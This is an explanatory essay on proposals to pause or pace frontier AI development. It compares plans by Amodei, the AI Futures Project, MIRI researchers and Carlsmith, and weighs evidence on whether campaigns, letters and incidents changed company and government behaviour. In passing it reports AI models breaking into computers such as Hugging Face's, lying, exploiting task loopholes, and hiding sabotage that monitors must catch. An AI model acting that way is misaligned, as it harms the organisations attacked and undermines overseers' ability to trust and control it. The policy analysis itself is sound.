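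Unrestrained development could concentrate power too, in the company or country that wins. Carlsmith notes that a delay might give people time to build better checks on that power, and that countries unconvinced by warnings about loss of control might support restraint for this reason. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and setting end dates for their authority. These protections would take years to negotiate and could fail in a crisis, when governments are most likely to demand emergency powers.

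## Which plans use delay as a bridge, and to what?

Longer pauses require more intrusive powers to enforce, so people who propose a delay need to say how much time they want and what they expect to have by the end. Their answers range from a year or two of better alignment research to several decades of building a new science.

The table compares five plans. The AI Futures Project devised Plan A and its fallback, Plan B, and calls a complete halt Plan S. The most detailed version of Plan S is an international agreement that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in 2025.

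| Plan | What the delay leads to | How long it lasts | Who must take part | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | Better-aligned models and stronger safeguards | An extra year or two | Frontier companies, then democracies, then China if possible | Outside evaluators confirm that the safeguards are adequate |
| Plan A | Years of open research with roughly human-level AI | About ten years | The United States and China, then everyone else | People become sure that AI is aligned |
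| Plan B | Whatever safety work fits into the American lead | Until China threatens to overtake | The United States | China's progress |
| Plan S | A mature science of alignment | Possibly decades | Almost every country | A record of solved problems and a scientific consensus |
| Carlsmith's staged restraint | AI systems that can safely do alignment research | At least a few years, spread over several stops | Companies under national law, and rival states if possible | Approval for the next level, where the rules apply again |

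### A year or two for alignment research

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps judge the alignment of training methods as well as finished models.
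2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the other two possible, because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can inspect the rival. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and has since started working with evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by the company can report a problem but cannot fine anyone. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace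 the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and for that reason doubts that the company winning the competition should set the pace.

The second step runs into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A law that binds every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

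In November Amodei outlined such a law, based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. It publicly discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
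- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

The law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

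The speed limit, a 60-day waiting period, is the only part of Amodei's plan with a specific number. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that the resulting four-month delay is well short of the extra year or two he asks for. The agency would have to add the rest by lengthening the waiting period or blocking models, so the total delay depends mostly on how strict a regulator that doesn't exist yet turns out to be.

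### A decade with human-level AI

Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. He wants many years, which is more than the American lead could provide, so he thinks the United States probably needs a deal with China.

His group, the AI Futures Project, describes such a deal in *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, they begin by declaring their computing infrastructure and suspending all training of new models worldwide. Inspectors would probably check that chips only run existing models.

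After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. They keep the weights secret because a hidden project could use them to start its own rapid self-improvement and terrorists could remove the safeguards.

Most of Plan A is therefore a slow advance, with a full stop only at certain points. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, expects development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, describe another pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. By then only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work, so people would still experience rapid change despite the slowdown.

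*AI 2040* aims for most of the extra years to fall in this period. In the online discussion, one author explained that Plan A relies largely on many people having access to roughly human-level AI for many years. The hope is that they will work out, for example, how to make an AI competent at philosophy before anyone hands it control. The plan gives researchers more capable models as well as more time, which answers the objection that a pause leaves researchers with nothing new to study.

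According to the paper, China would join because it has less computing power and expects to fall further behind, while the strongest opposition would probably come from the leading American companies, which stand to gain most if nobody slows down.

A deal like this could collapse while both countries have enormous data centres. The plan would therefore put the new ones where the rival could easily seize them. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move towards the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they arrived. Larsen thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious concern, inspections work, and both sides can rely on this threat of destruction. If any of these conditions fails, the new chips make a renewed race faster.

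Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and put the chance of a catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does.

Plan B applies if negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless of what anyone else does. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. Researchers would have only as much time as China's progress allowed, even if they needed more. Lifland presents this as a last resort, and it is the only plan in the table in which the decision to continue does not depend on safety.

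### A halt that could last decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from the premise that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Their agreement would work as follows:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training with more than 10^22 operations requires approval and monitoring.
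- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.
- Governments prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.
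- If diplomacy and sanctions fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The limit on training is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could have matched DeepSeek-R1 within the limit about 15 months later. So they want to restrict research as well as chips, even though they think restricting research is normally a bad idea.

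Almost every country would have to take part in the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China alone made a deal, someone else would catch up in only a couple of years. The two countries would lead a coalition, govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and offer other countries security and access to AI in return for joining.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it. They expect little from automated alignment research because early AI systems that do research may not be capable enough to solve the problem, more capable ones are more dangerous, and neither may be trustworthy. MIRI's leaders place more hope in enhancing human intelligence, which would also take a long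 time.

Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger. As long as no existing model can cause a catastrophe, inspectors only need to prevent the training of new ones. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to control who runs it and for what, which is far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt before AI could do a substantial part of AI research. Since Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, a halt that began now would probably need some of those controls.

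The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S, a halt, but expects even a well-designed version to collapse within about a decade. It cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after thirty years. If the halt collapsed, countries would resume the race, perhaps in the middle of a crisis and with hidden projects already under way. The group would prefer a halt if the treaty were stable and more capable AI did little for safety research, or if the risk added by more capable AI outweighed its help. It prefers Plan A because it expects treaties to fail and capable AI to be useful.

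The two plans differ less if Plan S has a second stage. The AI Futures Project thinks the best versions of Plan S would stop development and resume it carefully after several years of planning.

### Stopping only if a danger appears first

In a conditional commitment, a company promises to stop if its models develop a dangerous capability before it has the matching safeguard, so the pause has no fixed start or length.

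Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, made the case for such commitments in 2023. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause, including on work to improve chips and algorithms. He thought decades of pausing could be right. But he thought a campaign for this might instead produce a partial pause, such as a ban in only a few countries, or a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve algorithms. Researchers might then move abroad, and progress might jump when the ban ended. A badly enforced rule could also push cautious developers out of the field and leave it to reckless ones.

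Karnofsky was unsure whether a partial pause would be good on balance. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those of the time would probably help, even with weak enforcement, because it would show other countries that Americans took the danger seriously. He thought an executive order would do harm if the next president overturned it.

He liked conditional commitments because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away loses nothing by promising to stop if it appears. He expected companies to write imperfect first versions and improve them, and wanted governments to add stricter rules later.

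Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI extended the idea to the whole industry. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test should stop certain research and notify the other developers, who would stop related work too. They would resume after analysing the danger, taking precautions and meeting a safety threshold. Because competitors would also pause, developers would lose their main commercial reason for ignoring a failed test.

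Without such an arrangement, companies have made exceptions for competition. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised to pause if the company's models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The February 2026 revision promises a delay only if Anthropic is leading the race and its leaders consider the risk of catastrophe significant. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for halting development at a "critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

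Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is harder to hold Anthropic to than the one from 2023, because outsiders can check whether a model failed a test but not what a company's leaders believe.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would put a similar condition into law and reapply it at every level of capability. Suppose an AI can do a month of research without help. Before training its successor, the developer might have to show that monitors catch nearly all the sabotage that testers hide in the AI's work. For the next model, the regulator might also require evidence about the AI's motives.

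Carlsmith would use each stop mainly for automated alignment research, so that AI systems from one level help researchers make the next one safe. This requires rules for when developers must stop and how they can earn permission to continue. He expects such a plan to win more support than an indefinite ban. He also thinks the rules are necessary because governments will struggle to maintain a halt for decades, and researchers need to have made progress by the time it fails.

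### How hard is alignment?

Amodei, Lifland, Carlsmith, and Scher and colleagues all think a delay could make AI safer. They differ on how long it should be, mostly because they disagree about how quickly researchers will solve the problem.

A simple calculation shows how large this disagreement is. Suppose AI today has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, everyone would accept a 1 percent chance, and each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

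| Length of the delay | Share of the remaining risk that each year of research has to remove |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 86% |
| 10 years | 32% |
| 30 years | 12% |

The initial level of risk matters much less. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. With an initial risk of 25 percent, two years would be enough only if research removed 80 percent of the remaining risk each year.

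Amodei would not need such fast progress if he accepted a higher risk, but he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He believes the danger depends heavily on how carefully people build AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

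Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that companies have failed to solve. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

These views also imply different ways to advance safety research. Amodei expects engineers to learn quickly from existing models if companies put in the effort. Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project count on help from more capable AI. MIRI's researchers think that human understanding has to mature and that stronger models would add more danger than insight.

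Some evidence could bring the two sides closer. A short delay becomes more plausible if engineers find and correct the part of the training that led OpenAI's agents to attack other computers, and the correction still works in much stronger models, while the case for a long delay gets stronger if every new generation needs a new correction. But evidence from models below human level cannot settle the question if, as Irving expects, alignment changes once AI becomes more capable than its supervisors.

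### What would justify resuming?

Someone eventually has to decide whether the work is finished, and several of the plans are vague about this.

A regulator would have to decide which improvements count as "corresponding" in Amodei's phrase "corresponding improvements in safety and security." Evaluators would supply evidence, and the government would decide through a defined administrative procedure. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. If the law did not pass, each company would judge its own safeguards, and evaluators could only object.

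Scher and colleagues give the most detailed list of conditions but leave the exact terms open. They suggest that alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work, and that governments should be able to prevent misuse and stop dangerous models from spreading. They propose that a single, globally monitored project then develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power.

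Each extra condition makes it less likely that the halt will end on time. Carlsmith warns against demanding near-certainty, because other threats to civilisation continue in the meantime. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt may instead end because leaders suspect a hidden project is close to superintelligence. Those leaders may have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

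In Plan A, the United States and China would make many smaller decisions. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as their main way of settling the rules. Each government would see what the other's researchers were doing, object to whatever looked dangerous, and perhaps agree to ban it. Thousands of outside scientists could also point out mistakes. People would hand over control to AI only once they were certain it was aligned, but the plan cannot specify in advance what would make them certain. The unofficial summary also objects that Plan A gives companies too little reason to invest in safety research, although the plan's success depends entirely on that research.

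In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide the pace of AI development. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, and its members would represent the diversity of humanity. It would still need evaluators, because it could not work out whether a new model carries a risk of 1 percent or 10 percent. But evaluators have no special authority to decide whether other people should accept a 1 percent risk, and an assembly would have a better claim to make that choice.

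### Why approval is harder between rival states

Carlsmith thinks that within one country, a fairly ordinary regulator could permit companies to resume. The companies would submit safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and neutral officials would keep the companies' secrets.

Rival states have no officials whom both would trust in this way, so the United States would have to assume that any method it showed to an international body would reach China. Freezing development in both countries would preserve the American lead, but the United States would lose much of that lead by asking for permission to advance. Any hidden Chinese project could then use the methods it had disclosed, so each approval would also shorten how long the agreement could last.

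Safety research causes less trouble, because researchers can often share a method for detecting deception without revealing how to build a better model. The difficulty arises mainly when a government has to prove that a particular new system is safe.

The plans deal with this problem in different ways. Under Plan S, countries would postpone it by approving almost nothing until the halt ends, and would then develop superintelligence in one shared project. Amodei's first two steps need only regulators within democracies, and in the third, agreement with authoritarian states depends on whether anyone can verify it. Under Plan B, the United States would approve its own models. If it also tried to force restrictions on China, it could keep its methods secret, but Carlsmith fears the concentration of power that would follow.

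Under Plan A, both countries publish their algorithmic secrets. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find this very hard to accept, especially in the country that is ahead. He adds that they might lose little by it if their security is so poor that rivals can steal the algorithms anyway. Plan A expresses confidence that competent inspections would defeat a covert Chinese project. If inspections failed, the published algorithms would help that project finish sooner.

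## Can the campaign for a slowdown help even if no slowdown follows?

Workers who threaten to strike sometimes win a pay rise without striking. In a similar way, people who demand a slowdown might make AI safer even if developers carry on at full speed. Four things could happen:

- Legislators who hear demands for a ban start to see audits and incident reports as the moderate option.
- Companies that are each afraid to slow down alone discover that their rivals are worried too, and get political cover to act together.
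- A rival government sees that influential people in the other country want restraint, and takes an offer to negotiate more seriously.
- Engineers and officials build the tools for slowing down, such as inspections of computing power, before anyone needs them.

In principle, people could achieve all this through their own effort, without waiting for more capable AI. But politicians and companies have paid much more attention since AI systems started attacking real computers.

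### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading AI company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

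The letter had a clearer effect on politicians. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU AI Act published a reply. They rejected some of the letter's more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention and called for an international summit. Britain held one that November and asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Almost three years later, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because that framework required it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

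This path leads from a failed demand for a pause to a real slowdown, but every step has another possible cause. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians too, and some companies might have written safety policies anyway. Only the European Parliament's reply clearly refers to the letter.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

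Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The earlier statement may have made such a bill easier to propose, but the bill came eleven months later, after several AI break-ins that may also have prompted it.

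### Asking for the ability to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, published by AI company employees on 28 July 2026, made a milder request. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* therefore overstates the request.

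The letter's modest wording helped attract people who disagree about much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who also signed said he was "not in favor of stopping". The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates than employees overall.

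Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of "softpedaling". They wrote about security measures and oversight, which he thinks would be useless once recursive self-improvement is fully under way, and he worries that this makes the problem sound like an ordinary engineering challenge. His complaint is good if a letter is meant to get people to consider stricter rules, but weaker if it is meant to get inspections and agreements ready, since a complete halt would need those too.

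The letter gave companies a public justification for acting together, but so far they have not used it to slow down together. Three weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and hoped to coordinate with other companies, but Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide agreement could run into antitrust law. A letter can reassure a company that its rivals are also worried, but it does not remove that legal risk.

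Even so, changing expectations could matter a great deal. In Carlsmith's example of a race between two governments, going slowly is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more than about 46 percent likely to do the same. A campaign that raised this estimate from 40 to 50 percent would change the government's decision without changing the technology.

### Did the campaign or the incidents change company behaviour?

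The table lists the main moves by companies and the White House after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| When | What happened | Main reason given | Possible influence of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI freezes research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Little, since OpenAI did this immediately after the attack |
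| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run until 28 August | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI adopts the word "pacing" |
| September | Altman says OpenAI is open to slowing down, and Amodei publishes his essay on pacing | Growing risks from more capable AI | A researcher's public resignation and the July letter |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Showing that the industry can regulate itself | Outside evaluators, which Amodei had called for, are part of the Accord |
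| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next training run and tries a 14-day waiting period | Time to improve alignment and security | Protesters had just demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement |

The incidents and the models' growing abilities explain OpenAI's summer measures better than the letter does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's abilities as reasons and does not mention the letter. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release but continued smaller-scale work. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and monitor more of its training. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

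According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Altman gave a slightly different explanation, saying the slowdown came from an accumulation of research findings and not from a single decisive event. His account reduces the attack's role without increasing the campaign's, because the findings were about models becoming more capable and misbehaving in various ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

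By September it was harder to separate the two influences. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that drew more than a million views, accused both companies of gambling with people's safety. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Altman spoke to his staff days later. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed another break-in by one of its models that same week, so either the public statements or the break-in could have influenced him.

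That break-in had happened in January, but it could not create public pressure until Anthropic disclosed it eight months later. The 2023 letter got plenty of publicity, but campaigners had no comparable incidents to point to, and no leading company paused. These cases suggest that publicity and real evidence of danger work much better together. The political scientist John Kingdon made a similar argument about legislation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). A crisis briefly makes politicians willing to act, and they usually pick up proposals that somebody has already prepared.

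Anthropic's steps in November are the best evidence that campaigners influenced a company. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI laboratory. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Less than two weeks later, the company postponed its training run and announced its trial of a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents Amodei's proposal for a longer legal waiting period as a response to such concerns.

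Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no incident had triggered it, which makes outside pressure a more plausible explanation. But he had called for slower development in September, and a company probably needs more than eleven days to plan a delay and reassign over a hundred employees. The protesters may have affected the details or the timing. They didn't get what they asked for, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14 days could be extended.

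### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. The one-page document commits the companies to four levels of checks, including outside evaluations and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and none of its commitments requires anyone to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to that year's AI safety failures, which again credits the incidents more than the campaign.

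Someone who thinks demands for a ban make milder rules acceptable could count the Accord as a success. A president who had dismissed the dangers of AI as a hoax publicly endorsed outside evaluation. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of December.

However, a voluntary agreement can take the place of a law. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks celebrated it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary measures by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental laws. The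 effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If the same is true of AI, an agreement that nearly all the leading American companies have signed could weaken support for binding rules.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radical wing on its moderate wing the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg measured it in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or action on climate change, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderate group as more reasonable and supported it more, even though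 its description stayed the same. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

The distinction between radical goals and radical tactics matters because campaigners against AI mostly combine radical goals with conventional tactics. For example, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, used a blog post, *Stop!* (Ralston 2026), to make the extreme request that researchers "just walk away from building advanced AI". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) describes another recent campaign, Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI. The experiments give little reason to expect that such demands alone will make moderate groups more popular.

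A real protest campaign seems to have had a small effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose two to three percentage points from about 50 percent. Support tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, but this was not an experiment, so something else may have contributed.

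Older research suggests that it matters who makes the moderate request. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and only 17 percent agreed. When the researchers first asked other students to volunteer two hours a week for at least two years, all of them refused, but 50 percent then agreed to the zoo trip. In a second experiment, 56 percent agreed if the same person made both requests, but only about 11 percent did if someone else made the smaller one. The students seemed to be responding to a concession, and hearing an extreme request did not help by itself.

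If politics works the same way, Casar's narrower ban may benefit because he first asked for a much broader one, but Amodei's waiting period would gain little from the broader bill. Persuading Congress is very different from persuading a student to do a small favour, though, and companies fighting a law have far more at stake than a student does. Legislators also compare bills directly, so a senator choosing between a ban and mandatory audits may prefer the audits even if hearing about the ban doesn't make audits more attractive in themselves.

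### Would China notice?

A demand for restraint can give another government some evidence of what Americans want, but making one requires little sacrifice. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable: it can give something up immediately, or it can arrange to lose something later if it breaks its promise. When employees sign a letter, their government does neither. Postponing a training run at least appears to involve a sacrifice, and a law that binds every American company would be more convincing still.

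The US government has sent mixed signals. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation. But on the day he signed the Accord, Trump also promised not to "stifle" AI. A Chinese official who read *Pacing the Frontier* would learn much more about AI researchers' worries than about what the president would agree to.

The closest precedent is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for a freeze in 1983, but neither country froze its arsenal. In 1987, the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that the anti-nuclear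 movement helped push President Reagan towards negotiations. Other historians give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

A visible campaign can also send Chinese leaders the wrong message. If they think both countries would benefit from going slowly, signs of American restraint make it safer for them to cooperate. If they mainly want to win, the same signs suggest that they can gain ground by waiting for American companies to hold back. Campaigners can reduce this risk by demanding an agreement that restrains both countries, as Team Human does.

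### What do polls measure?

Most Americans supported a pause even before the incidents of 2026. In April 2023, YouGov told people about the Future of Life Institute's letter and the "profound risks" it described, then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent said they would and 13 percent said they would not. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question that year and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

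The 18-point gap between these two polls is larger than the 12-point rise in worry about AI's speed that two other polls recorded during 2026, so it is hard to tell how much either the campaign or the incidents changed people's minds. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it met those conditions with people who want it permanently off the table.

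Campaigners can use such polls to show legislators that restraint is popular. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and the polls don't show whether respondents would vote differently because of AI or accept slower medical progress in exchange for a slowdown.

### Backlash and false alarms

Campaigners can lose support by choosing unpopular tactics. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement behind them. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares American counties near civil rights protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote there by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In 1968, violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. So radical tactics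 can hurt a movement's cause even if they help its moderate groups by comparison.

Polarisation is a separate danger, because half the country can turn against a demand simply because the other half supports it. By October 2026, Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to think AI was advancing too quickly. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", which suggests that some Republicans may distrust a proposal because it comes from him. The organisers of the 2025 statement dealt with this by recruiting well-known people from both parties. A ban sponsored only by Sanders and Casar, two of the most left-wing members of Congress, lacks that protection.

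Warnings can also lose credibility if nothing bad happens. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than otherwise expected in areas where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation above average. Residents had apparently learned to ignore the warnings.

Some readers may remember the 2023 letter as predicting a disaster within six months, although the people who signed it made no such prediction. Amodei's view that a pause made no sense in 2023 gives critics another reason to ask why they should listen this time. Companies that issue warnings also face suspicion that they are advertising how powerful their products are. Sceptics can point to the rise of about 7 percent in Anthropic's shares after it announced its delay, but investors may instead have been reacting to rumours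 of a major codebreaking breakthrough that had circulated that weekend.

Campaigners can protect their credibility by saying in advance what would justify a slowdown and what would end it. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. The company's framework described a dangerous level of hacking ability, and OpenAI slowed development when the model seemed close to that level, then resumed after strengthening its safeguards. If outsiders can check whether the model was that capable, such a warning doesn't become a false alarm just because no disaster follows.

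## Why do some people call pausing a distraction?

Even a pause campaign that keeps its credibility uses up money, talent and political goodwill. Critics who call pausing a distraction think these would do more good elsewhere. Some would use them to address the harms AI already causes, others to prepare society for more capable models, bring AI companies under outside control, or do technical safety research.

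### The harms AI already causes

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They named worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them.

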